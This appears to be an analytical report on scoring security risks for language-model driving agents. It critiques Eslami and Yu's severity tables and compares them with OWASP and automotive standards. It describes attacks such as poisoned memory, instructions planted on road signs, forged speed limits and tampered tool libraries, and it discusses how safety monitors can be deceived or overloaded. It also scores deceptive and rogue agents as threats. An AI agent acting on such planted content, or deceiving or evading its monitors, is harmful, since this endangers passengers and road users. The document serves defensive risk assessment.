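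Eslami and Yu propose similar limits for an optional safety-monitor agent in their design. It would check whether a proposal fits the scene, recent events and the car's usual behaviour. It would have little authority, and its memory and tools would be separate from those of the other agents. If it stopped responding, the car would rely on the fixed checks or a cautious default.

These limits keep a deceived monitor from approving a collision, but it can still make the car needlessly cautious. Suppose the Driving Strategy Agent makes a proposal every ten seconds, or 360 an hour. A monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of good proposals would interfere about four times an hour. If each rejection makes the car brake, the monitor becomes a hazard. A cautious default has the same drawback, because an attacker who wants the car to drive slowly might succeed by overloading the monitor instead of deceiving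 it.

Speed is also a problem, since the model-based checks in SafeCoop took up to about three seconds. A monitor that slow could review a route or a new long-term preference before the car acts on it, but the fixed rules would have to decide on a lane change or an emergency stop before the monitor finished.

The benefit of a monitor also depends on where it gets its information. If it reads the same text summary as the Driving Strategy Agent, including a false 40 km/h limit for maintenance work, it will probably accept a low speed. The two models' agreement then adds little evidence, because both rely on the same false message. A monitor that also receives the measured speeds of nearby cars could detect that they are still driving at 90 km/h.

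## How the severity scores change when nobody is driving

Without a driver, a car loses one of the checks on its agents' mistakes, so some threats should become more serious. To estimate how much more serious, Eslami and Yu scored the fifteen threats on the OWASP list for a human-driven car and for one that drives itself, each with agents of low, medium and high agency. Across the six resulting tables, the scores vary more with the level of agency than with whether a human is driving.

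### Four ratings for each threat

Each threat gets four ratings:

- **Safety impact**: how much the threat affects the car's safety and control.
- **Stealth**: how hard the attack is to detect.
- **Persistence**: whether the effect survives across sessions or spreads through memory.
- **Distortion of meaning**: how far the threat distorts goals, intentions or decisions. Eslami and Yu call this semantic misalignment.

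A rating is low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4), and the severity score is the sum:

severity = safety impact + stealth + persistence + distortion of meaning

Totals therefore run from 4 to 16. A total of 4 to 7 counts as low, 8 to 10 as medium, 11 to 13 as high and 14 to 16 as critical.

The paper does not state which of its six agency levels count as low, medium or high in the tables. Memory poisoning gets the lowest possible persistence rating at low agency, presumably because a low-agency agent has little lasting memory.

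### Memory poisoning through all six tables

| Who drives, and agency | Safety impact | Stealth | Persistence | Distortion of meaning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Human, medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Human, high | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Software, low | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Software, medium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Software, high | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

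In the human-driven car, moving from low to medium agency raises persistence by two levels and the other ratings by one. The larger rise in persistence makes sense, since a false entry can last only if the agent keeps a memory. Persistence stays at 1 when a low-agency car becomes driverless, because the agent still has hardly any memory to poison.

The stealth ratings are harder to understand. At high agency, stealth is rated 3 with or without a driver, although a driver is the person most likely to notice a car travelling at 40 km/h where it normally travels at 80.

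The experiment with the false note about 45 km/h belongs in the medium or high rows, because the agent had long-term memory. A critical safety impact implies something worse than the low speeds in that experiment, perhaps a rear-end collision with faster traffic, but Eslami and Yu do not explain individual ratings.

### All fifteen totals

Two of the 90 printed totals don't match their ratings. For code execution in a human-driven car with high agency, the ratings are 4, 3, 4 and 3, which add up to 14, but the paper prints 13. For memory poisoning in a self-driving car with low agency, the ratings add up to 6, but the paper prints 7. The table below uses the corrected sums.

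| Threat | Human, low | Human, medium | Human, high | Software, low | Software, medium | Software, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Tool misuse | 5 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Privilege compromise | 6 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 14 |
| Resource overload | 4 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Cascading hallucination | 6 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Intent breaking | 6 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
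| Misaligned and deceptive behaviour | 7 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Untraceability | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 13 |
| Identity spoofing | 6 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Overwhelming the human | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Remote code execution | 6 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Communication poisoning | 6 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Rogue agents | 6 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Human attacks on multi-agent systems | 5 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
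| Human manipulation | 7 | 11 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| **Average** | **5.5** | **9.3** | **11.7** | **8.1** | **11.6** | **13.5** |

The memory-poisoning correction changes little because 6 and 7 are both in the low band. The other correction moves code execution from high to critical, making it the only critical threat in any human-driven car.

All fifteen threats score low when a human drives and agency is low. When software drives and agency is high, ten become critical, four become high, and only one, overwhelming the human, stays low.

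### Agency compared with the driver

Raising agency from low to high adds 6.1 points on average when a human drives and 5.3 when software drives. Removing the driver adds 2.6 points at low agency, 2.3 at medium and 1.8 at high.

This comparison somewhat favours agency, because going from low to high agency is two steps, while removing the driver is one. One step up in agency adds between 1.9 and 3.8 points, about as much as removing the driver, or somewhat more. On safety impact alone, the two effects are nearly equal. The average safety rating is 2.0 for both a human-driven car with medium agency and a self-driving car with low agency. When agency is one level higher in each, both averages are about 2.9.

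More surprisingly, the tables suggest that high-agency agents in a human-driven car are a bigger security problem than low-agency agents in a self-driving car. For fourteen of the fifteen threats, at least one of the four ratings is higher in the human-driven car and none is lower. The remaining threat, untraceability, has identical ratings in both cars.

That is plausible for privacy, or for an assistant that can unlock the doors. It is less convincing for driving, because a person at the wheel can ignore bad advice. A high safety rating for poisoned memory in a human-driven car seems justified only if the driver usually does what the agent suggests. Drivers who trust a good assistant may well follow its suggestions, but neither of Eslami and Yu's case studies included a driver.

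Removing the driver also affects the ratings unevenly. Across all fifteen threats and three agency levels, it adds 100 points: 40 for safety impact, 31 for distortion of meaning, 18 for persistence and 11 for stealth. The increase for stealth looks too small, given how much a watching driver might notice. The increase for distortion looks too large, because a false preference misstates the owner's wishes just as badly whether or not a person is driving. Without the distortion ratings, removing the driver adds an average of only 1.8, 1.5 and 1.3 points per threat at the three agency levels.

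A different scoring system also gives the human a modest weight. OWASP's AIVSS, a March 2026 draft for scoring security risks in agents, starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale from 0 to 10 for software flaws. It then adds an uplift for what the agent can do:

uplift = (10 − base score) × (sum of agent factors / 10) × exploit maturity

There are ten agent factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include lasting memory, powerful tools, contact with other agents, and the ability to act without a person's approval. In one worked example, a disgruntled employee poisons the database that a public-relations agent uses as memory. The base score is 5.8, the factors add up to 7.5 and the exploit maturity is 0.97, so the result is

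5.8 + 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 8.9

If a person had to approve everything this agent did, one factor would drop from 1 to 0 and the score would fall to 8.4. The drop is small because the scoring system gives ten factors equal weight. The system can also lower the final score by up to a third for strong protective measures. Neither this drop nor the driver's effect in the six tables measures how many attacks people catch.

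### Threats that do not get worse

Eslami and Yu compare severity scores for a human-driven and a self-driving car in 45 cases. The self-driving car's score is higher in 37, the same in six and lower in two. These scores don't support their conclusion that autonomous operation "amplifies every threat category, regardless of agency level".

The only two scores that fall are those for overwhelming the human, at medium and high agency. These lower scores don't account for the remote staff shared across a driverless fleet. Human manipulation has the same ratings with and without a driver at every agency level. At high agency, resource overload and human attacks on multi-agent systems also stay at 11.

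The score for resource overload at high agency stays at 11 when the driver is removed, which is doubtful. If a flood of requests slows down the agents in a human-driven car, the driver can carry on without them, but a driverless car that relies on its agents for proposals may have to stop. Accordingly, removing the driver adds 4 points at low agency and 3 at medium agency. There is no obvious reason for this effect to disappear at high agency, where the score is still well below the maximum of 16.

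The untraceability score at low agency rises the most, from 5 to 10. A driver can tell investigators what the car did and what the assistant advised. In an empty car, investigators have only the records, so gaps in them matter more.

At high agency, the safety impact of identity spoofing rises two levels, from medium to critical, which is more than for any other threat. The earlier experiments suggest this is because a person who is driving can ignore a forged speed limit, whereas software may slow down at once. But part of the jump comes from a low starting point. In the same human-driven car, communication poisoning gets a high safety rating, although a forged identity is often how the false message enters the channel. It is hard to see why the earlier stage of an attack should have only a medium safety impact if the later stage has a high one.

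### Which threats rank highest

Eslami and Yu also find that threats to meaning take most of the top places in the tables. They name memory poisoning, cascading hallucination, intent breaking, misaligned behaviour and rogue agents. In a self-driving car with high agency, these five have an average severity score of 15.0, compared with 12.7 for the other ten.

The method favours this result because distortion of meaning is one of the four things it scores. Without that rating, privilege compromise, an old kind of permissions problem, ties at 11 points in the same column with the newer reasoning problems of memory poisoning, cascading hallucination and intent breaking.

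Code execution is the clearest exception. It ranks first or joint first in four of the six tables, and it is the only critical threat in a self-driving car with medium agency. Eslami and Yu's scores therefore give a carmaker good reason to start with a conventional security question, whether the agent can run code at all, even though they are right that conventional security cannot deal with a false but well-formed belief.

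Rankings also change with the method and the example. In OWASP's worked examples, manipulation of an agent's goals ranks last of ten risks, with a score of 7.1. But when OWASP surveyed contributors to the project in December 2025, they ranked it behind only access-control failures and unsafe interaction with critical systems. The low score comes from a scenario in which an online assistant with no tools gradually starts giving inaccurate answers. Manipulated goals would matter more in an agent that chooses a car's route, the case Eslami and Yu had in mind when they gave intent breaking a score of 15.

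### The trouble with adding ranks

The four levels are ranks, so they don't show how far apart the levels are. "High" is worse than "medium", but there is no basis for assuming that the gap between them equals the gap between "low" and "medium", or that one step of stealth is worth one step of safety. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, argues that adding or multiplying such ranks has no mathematical foundation. He points out that nobody would try to multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", but multiplying them seems reasonable once they are assigned numbers.

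The choice of numbers for the four severity levels affects one of the findings. The table shows how many points removing the driver would add on average if the levels counted as 1, 2, 4 and 8, which keeps their order but makes each level twice as bad as the one below.

| Numbers for the four levels | Low agency | Medium agency | High agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 7.0 |

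As the agents become more capable, the driver seems to matter less with the original numbers but more with the doubled ones. The ratings are not enough to determine which is right. Agency still has the larger effect on the doubled scale, where going from low to high agency adds 10.3 points with a driver and 14.1 without one.

Adding also lets a high rating on one measure disappear behind low ratings on the others. Imagine an attack that makes a car accelerate towards a pedestrian, once and in plain view, without altering any stored goal. Its score could be

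4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7

which is in the low band. A false preference that makes the car take a slightly slower route for months could get

1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13

and count as high. None of the fifteen threats has exactly these ratings, so this is a fault in the method that the published scores happen to avoid. It would matter to a carmaker who used the same sum for a new threat.

Krisper raises a related objection to engineering failure analysis, which gives an easily detected fault a lower score even though the hazard is no smaller. Detection helps only if someone can act in time, so an obvious attack on a car travelling at 30 km/h, 10 metres from a crossing, may be as dangerous as a hidden one.

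Some of the ratings also don't help rank the threats. In a human-driven car, the safety impact is low for all fifteen threats at low agency and medium for all fifteen at medium agency. In a self-driving car with medium agency, ten threats are rated high on all four measures and tie at 12, so a security team with money to fix only three of them couldn't use the scores to choose which.

OWASP advises users of its scoring system not to average scores across findings, and to read scores by band instead of by decimal. The averages in the large table break that rule. They are a convenient summary of Eslami and Yu's scores, but the direct comparison of ratings is better evidence because it doesn't involve adding scores together.

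### Would other experts choose the same numbers?

Eslami and Yu define each measure in a short phrase. They do not report how many people assigned the ratings or whether anyone repeated the process. Other experts might have assigned different ratings.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated 30 security measures on a scale from 0 to 3. They agreed exactly on 60% and were within one level on 96.7%. If two experts on cars disagreed as often, they would differ on about 1.6 of the four ratings for each threat. The choice of expert could then easily account for a difference of one or two points between threats. The averages are steadier because some disagreements cancel out, unless the experts share the same bias.

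Severity bands can be more reproducible than this suggests. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, eight people from academia and industry scored threats with OWASP's system. Their answers produced the same band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases. But each person filled in 21 detailed items per threat, and a formula turned those into a band, which leaves less room for opinion than choosing directly between "medium" and "high".

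In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 85% of the evaluators considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% still found it helpful. Agreement among experts doesn't prove that a score is accurate, since all eight can share a mistaken idea of what a driver would notice.

### Severity without likelihood

None of the four ratings measures how likely an attack is. In a self-driving car with high agency, remote code execution scores 16 and intent breaking scores 15. But remote code execution requires a flaw in a tool, while an occupant can cause intent breaking with a vague instruction on an ordinary trip. If intent breaking happens thousands of times as often, the one-point difference is a poor guide to which threat needs attention first.

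OWASP's system roughly adjusts for this with its exploit-maturity multiplier, which is 1.00 for attacks that criminals already use, 0.97 for attacks that someone has demonstrated, and 0.50 for purely theoretical ones. The poisoned-database attack would score 7.4 instead of 8.9 if it were purely theoretical. Eslami and Yu's tables have no such adjustment, so the false speed note, which they tested, gets the same score as the gradual drift in preferences, which they did not test.

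A fuller approach comes from Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, a method for assessing one particular installation of an agent. The analyst begins with a specific harm, works out what an attacker must achieve to cause it, and lists the possible routes to each objective. The likelihood of a route depends on the attacker's skill and on the defences in the way. For each objective, the analyst takes the easiest route. The attacker needs all the objectives, so the hardest one sets the overall likelihood:

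likelihood = minimum over objectives (maximum over routes)

risk = likelihood × impact

The example is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, which a software developer uses to answer customers' emails. A malicious customer who wants other customers' data has to mislead the agent and then get the data out. The risk score was 9, the highest possible. Putting the agent's code in a container without network access left the score at 9, because the agent could still send the data by email or in a chat message. Restricting who it could email and cleaning the links in its messages cut the score to 3, although misleading the agent remained just as easy.

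If applied to a car, this method would treat the driver differently than Eslami and Yu's tables do. To cause a crash with a false message, an attacker has to get the message accepted and then have it change how the car moves. A driver makes the second step harder, which lowers the likelihood of a crash but not the harm it would cause. Eslami and Yu combine likelihood and harm in one severity score, which makes it hard to work out what a person in the car is supposed to prevent.

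Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihoods still depend on expert judgement, and that their formula may underestimate the risk when several moderately easy routes combine. They also tested the method on a single agent, whereas the car design has two that pass information to each other. Krisper's objection applies to their method too, since they multiply ranks.

Krisper would replace ranks with estimated ranges and probabilities. That is clearly better for a mechanical part with years of failure records, but hardly any such records exist for attacks on agents in cars. A probability such as 0.3% per year would be a guess that readers could mistake for a measurement. A coarse scale at least makes the uncertainty visible, provided nobody reads too much into the totals.

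### No score for supervised driving

The six tables cover cars that a human drives and cars that drive themselves, but they leave out supervised driving, which is how people use Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The omission is odd because both authors also contributed to the work by Yu and colleagues, which sorts cars into a grid of nine combinations of autonomy and agency, with a middle row for assisted and supervised driving.

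Memory poisoning at high agency scores 12 with a human driver and 15 without, but supervised driving has no score. Using the midpoint, 13.5, would ignore that how much the driver helps depends on the error. A score of 12 may be about right when the car slows down on an open road, while 15 is closer when it accelerates at a crossing or its behavior changes slowly.

Overwhelming the human could be a worse threat in supervised driving than in either of the scored cases, because a supervising driver has to answer the questions while watching for errors in a car that is already driving itself.

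### What the tables are good for

The tables work best as a checklist that a design team can use to consider all fifteen threats, including dull ones such as missing records, and to reconsider each one whenever the agents gain a new ability. Comparing one threat across the six settings is also safer than comparing different threats in one setting, because the same people presumably interpreted that threat the same way each time.

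The separate ratings are more useful than a total such as 12 because they point to specific remedies. A high persistence rating suggests that the team needs a way to find and delete false entries, including any copies. A high stealth rating calls for better monitoring and records. A high safety rating calls for fixed limits that hold whatever the agent believes.

The scores also support Eslami and Yu's recommendation to treat agency as a design choice. If the designers of a self-driving car limit its agents to medium instead of high agency, twelve of the fifteen totals fall and none rises. Critical threats drop from ten to one, code execution. The scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements of attacks, but the experiments on tools and memory also suggest that less agency reduces risk, since an attacker cannot misuse a permission the agent lacks.

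OWASP gives similar advice when an agent's abilities account for most of the score. In its example of manipulated goals, the underlying flaw scores only 2.1, and the agent's abilities raise the score to 7.1. Fixing the flaw alone would achieve little, so OWASP recommends restricting the agent's independence and tools, shortening how long it keeps memories, or adding human oversight. Human oversight is hard to provide in a driverless car, so designers must rely on the other restrictions.

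Eslami and Yu also suggest that a car could temporarily lower its agents' agency when it detects an attack or a fault. For example, it might stop using long-term memory and plan only from the map and its sensors. They acknowledge that an attacker could fake signs of an attack to make the car keep switching off functions its occupants rely on.

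## Scoring the same threats by automotive safety standards

Carmakers were rating risks long before cars had language-model agents, and they use different methods for attacks and faults. The main standards are ISO/SAE 21434 for attacks, which SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2021, and ISO 26262 for faults, which dates from 2011 and was revised in 2018. ISO/SAE 21434 includes a rating for how hard an attack is to carry out, which Eslami and Yu's severity scores lack. ISO 26262 includes a rating for whether people can still avert the harm.

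### How carmakers rate an attack

Under ISO/SAE 21434, engineers carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) sets out the steps. The analyst lists the parts of the car worth protecting, describes the damage that compromising them could cause, and works out the paths an attacker could take. The analyst then rates the impact of the damage and the feasibility of each path. Together these ratings give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the carmaker decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

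Analysts rate impact from negligible to severe in four categories: safety, finances, operation and privacy. Feasibility runs from very low to high. The standard's example matrix combines them like this:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The false roadside message that slowed a car to 36 km/h on a highway has a severe safety impact if a faster vehicle could hit the car from behind and kill someone. With medium feasibility, the risk value is then 4. The matrix has no separate term for a driver, so the value can easily be 4 whether or not someone is supervising.

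Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, give a formula that merges the four impact ratings. The levels count as 0, 1, 10 and 100:

impact = 10 × (safety + financial) + operational + privacy

A severe safety impact adds 1,000 points. A false preference for slightly slower routes could score high under Eslami and Yu's method, but here it might have only a moderate operational impact, which adds 1 point. Although the formula's priorities make more sense for road safety, a team that worked down the resulting list might never reach the false preference.

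### How feasible are a sign, a false memory and a tampered library?

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating attack feasibility. The simplest is based only on how the attacker reaches the target. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access.

Another method uses part of CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws. Breier and Hou show that it also gives every physical attack the lowest rating. The score is

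E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

where V depends on the attacker's route, C on the attack's complexity, P on the privileges it needs, and U on whether a user has to do something. For a physical attack, V is 0.20 and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Anything up to 1.05 counts as very low.

Neither method fits a planted sign well, because the attacker touches neither the car nor any network. For severe harm, an analyst who classifies the attack as physical gets a risk value of 2, while one who treats the camera as a nearby channel, like an adjacent network, gets 4 under the simplest method. A passenger who tells the assistant something false is just as hard to classify.

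The remaining method adds up points for the effort an attack requires:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
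| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The next table uses these points to score three attacks from the earlier sections, each under easier and harder conditions. The points are illustrative, not published ratings. The risk values are all based on the same severe harm, so they vary only with feasibility.

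| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, car uses an off-the-shelf model | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | High | 5 |
| Sign, car uses a private model | 17 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 21 | Low | 3 |
| False preference, spoken in the cabin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | High | 5 |
| False driving experiences, written into a supplier's database | 17 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Very low | 2 |
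| Tool library, changed by a supplier's employee | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 15 | Medium | 4 |
| Tool library, changed by an outsider | 17 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 40 | Very low | 2 |

When several attack paths lead to the same threat, the standard gives the example of rating the threat by the most feasible path. Rated this way, the sign and the false preference are both highly feasible, and the tampered library is somewhat less so. The sign's rating depends on whether the attacker can practise on the same model beforehand. If not, they may need months of trials with a real car. An attacker can plant the false preference without preparation, given some time in the cabin and an assistant that stores what it hears.

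The library shouldn't go to the bottom of the list, though, because none of the five factors reflects the number of cars an attack can reach. A sign affects the cars that pass it, and a false preference usually affects one car or one user's profile, but a tampered library could affect every car that installs it.

These ratings also shift easily. Breier and Hou found that a single hardware attack, which disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses, could get any of the four ratings, depending on who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the method. Ratings for planted text probably shift even more, because devising a sign that works may take weeks, but anyone with a printer can then copy it. Evaluators of smart cards rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not separate the two, though doing so would suit attacks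 on agents well.

The band for high feasibility is so wide that a useful defence can leave an attack's rating unchanged. Suppose the car stores a new speed preference only after the owner approves it. A passenger's window of opportunity then changes from moderate to difficult, which raises the total from 4 to 10, but the attack still counts as highly feasible.

The points also don't show how often an attack succeeds against a given model. The memory attack on the agent Hermes worked far more often with one language model than with another, although the attacker's time, expertise and equipment could be identical. Breier and Hou cite earlier work on machine-learning models in automated driving, in which Schröder and Breier concluded that no single value can express the attacker's effort.

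### How carmakers rate a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers imagine one happening in a particular driving situation and rate three things:

- **Severity** runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that may well be fatal.
- **Exposure** runs from E1, a situation that hardly ever arises, to E4, one that takes up more than a tenth of driving time.
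- **Controllability** runs from C1, where at least 99% of people could avoid the harm, through C2, where 90% to 99% could, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

The result is an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, the strictest, which determines how rigorously engineers must develop and test the safeguards against the malfunction. Below A, ordinary quality management is enough. The standard uses a table to assign the level, but adding the three numbers gives the same answer: 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D.

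If a car slows without good reason on a fast road, severity is S3 because a lorry might hit the car from behind, and exposure is E4 because many cars spend much of their time on such roads. These ratings are illustrative.

| Who can intervene | Controllability | Sum | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver, who presses the accelerator at once | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | B |
| A driver who is sometimes too late | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | C |
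| Nobody | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

For the same mistake by the car, the required level rises from B to D as human help disappears. The scale therefore covers supervised driving, which Eslami and Yu's tables do not. It also requires the engineer to justify assuming that the driver will help. Aliebrahimi's simulator study found a takeover rate of about half, far below 90%. Read literally, that would put supervised driving at C3, the same as a car with no driver. The study is too small to settle the rating, but C1 would need much better evidence than anyone has published for attacks on agents.

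The absence of a driver doesn't automatically mean C3, because controllability also covers other people on the road. Even for an empty car, C2 could be right if more than 90% of the drivers behind it would brake or change lanes in time. A car that accelerates towards a pedestrian would get a harsher rating, since the pedestrian has little chance of getting out of the way.

An analyst who uses ISO 26262 to rate attacks should keep exposure high unless the attacker cannot choose the driving situation. The standard was written for faults, and a lower exposure rating is reasonable for a random fault that is dangerous only in a situation that seldom occurs. If fog takes up less than 1% of driving time, for instance, exposure falls to E2, and an S3, C3 malfunction that is dangerous only in fog needs level B instead of D. The same reduction isn't justified for an attack if the attacker can wait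 for fog.

Reusing existing parts is another source of error. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that a component's integrity level may rest on the assumption that a human driver will compensate when it fails. That level may be too low in a driverless car, even though the component hasn't changed. *Controllability and Driving Automation*, a 2025 SAE paper, objects that makers of parts with no role in automated driving face stricter requirements, higher costs and less reuse when those parts go into automated cars. The complaint is understandable, but a failure that a driver used to correct is more dangerous in a car without one.

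Even with a driver, the ratings involve judgement, so a D rating can look more exact than it is. The University of York's *Controllability in a highly automated driving context* (2020) describes engineers using controllability, severity and exposure to make subjective assessments of accident risk.

### Adding the driver to an attack analysis

*TARA+* (Bolovinou, Atmaca and colleagues, 2019) adds controllability to the analysis of attacks and splits it into one part for the driver and one for the driving system. The paper applies the method, designed for Level 3 cars, whose drivers must take over when prompted, to automated driving in cities and on highways.

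The calculation starts with a weighted sum of the attack's effects on safety, operation, money and privacy. In a version that Loskin (2023), in *TARA+AD*, adapted from it, each effect scores from 0 to 3:

impact value = 3 × safety + 2 × operational + financial + privacy

An attack with the worst safety effect, a moderate operational effect of 2 and no other effects would have an impact score of 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13 out of a possible 21. TARA+ converts this score into a factor and adjusts it for controllability. A table then combines the adjusted impact with the attack's probability to give a risk level from "quality management", the lowest, to "critical".

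For the driving system, controllability runs from 0 (best) to 4 (worst). It is 0 if the system detects the attack and has enough redundancy to carry on normally, 3 if it detects the attack but must limit its operation to stay safe, and 4 if it cannot detect the attack.

This scale suits attacks on agents because it separates problems the car detects from problems it doesn't. A car that detects a blocked camera might score 3, since it can slow down or stop. A car that has accepted a forged road closure or has a poisoned preference scores 4. The score for the forged closure could drop to 0 if the car's software compared it with reports from other cars and rejected it.

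Benyahya and colleagues consider the approach sound but argue that it doesn't apply at Levels 4 and 5 because it depends on a driver who can intervene. That claim seems too strong, since an analyst can leave out the driver's part and still use the system's. Their method, TARA 2.0, makes the SAE level a factor in the risk and allows for help from people in the car or at a remote centre. Remote help needs a cautious rating, however, because staff can only correct errors they learn about.

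In practice, engineers can also leave controllability out of the analysis. Loskin compared seven methods against 20 criteria drawn from a draft of ISO/SAE 21434, and TARA+, together with the methods it borrows from, met 18 of them. But when she turned TARA+ into a spreadsheet with engineers at Virtual Vehicle, an Austrian research centre, they postponed the adjustment for controllability to a later design phase. The spreadsheet does not distinguish between a car with a human driver and a fully autonomous one, so both will get the same rating unless the analyst remembers to account for the difference by hand.

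### Do the standards need predictable components?

Eslami and Yu object that automotive standards assume components with fixed, predictable behaviour. A language model may respond differently to two wordings of the same request, and nobody can list all its possible mistakes in advance.

But neither standard requires such a list to rate a hazard. An ISO 26262 analysis starts from what the car does, such as slowing for no reason, and the harm to the people behind it is the same whether the cause is a broken sensor or a deceived agent. An ISO/SAE 21434 analysis likewise starts from the damage. The objection therefore fails on this point, and the worked example above did not need a theory of how language models fail.

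An agent that slows down for a validly signed but false message may be working as its designers intended. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so its methods can miss this case. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that misreads a dirty sign. *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues* (Czekster, 2025) lists it among the main references for carmakers, alongside ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434. Gradual drift in an agent's memory remains hard to assess under all three standards because there is no clear moment when the danger begins and a driver could react.

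The objection is strongest after the rating is assigned, when the carmaker has to show that the car meets it. Level D requires evidence that a part will reliably meet its specification. Nobody can yet provide that evidence for a language model that reads signs, messages and its own memory, and the defences in the earlier sections let far too many attacks through.

ISO 26262 offers a way around this by allowing engineers to divide a level D requirement between two independent parts, so that one meets level D and the other needs only ordinary quality management. In Eslami and Yu's design, the fixed safety check would have to meet level D, and the Driving Strategy Agent could remain unpredictable. This division could work for a lane change into an occupied lane, which the check already blocks.

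The arrangement fails for the unwarranted slowdown as long as the check accepts 36 km/h on a fast road. To meet the requirement, the carmaker would have to either add a rule that compares the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic or confirm the reported limit from another source. Either addition would have to be developed to level D. The two parts must also be independent, so the check cannot take its speed limit from the agent's summary.

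### What the rules require in late 2026

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. UN Regulation No. 155, adopted by the UN's vehicle-regulation forum, is binding in the countries that apply it, which include European Union members but not the United States. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* explains that the regulation requires two approvals. The manufacturer needs a certificate for how it manages cybersecurity over a car's life, and each vehicle type needs its own approval, which includes showing that it can detect and respond to attacks. According to Benyahya and colleagues, the manufacturer must renew its certificate every three years.

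The regulation requires a carmaker to assess the risks to the whole vehicle, including any agent that can influence its speed or route, but sets no specific test for language-model agents. An annex lists threats the assessment must consider. Breier and Hou mention two kinds from this list, stolen cryptographic keys and debugging ports left open after development. The list also includes spoofed V2X messages and Sybil attacks. It has no entry for instructions planted on a sign or false statements in an agent's memory, so a carmaker has to identify these threats itself.

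A companion rule, Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. Its aim, according to Benyahya and colleagues, is to show that an update doesn't add cyber risks or weaken the car's security. An update that replaces an agent's model can change how often an attack works, even if the agent's tools and permissions stay the same. A carmaker should therefore repeat the tests for planted instructions and poisoned memory after such an update, though neither regulation names those tests.

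A newer UN rule, Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and to give stronger warnings if not. These requirements support a better controllability rating, but they don't prove that an attentive driver will recognise a false road closure.

The UN forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft requires manufacturers to run an audited safety management system, to present a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe, and to monitor and report on its performance in use. These duties apply to the driving system as a whole, whatever kind of software it contains. The safety argument would therefore need to cover an agent that proposes speeds and routes, but probably not one that only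 plays music.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, comes closest to addressing the model itself. This voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component, control over its training and test data, an argument that its remaining errors are acceptable, and monitoring after release. For a Driving Strategy Agent, the carmaker would have to define what counts as an unsafe proposal and show how the rest of the car limits the harm. The specification sets no maximum rate for successful prompt injection, so the carmaker has to choose and justify one.
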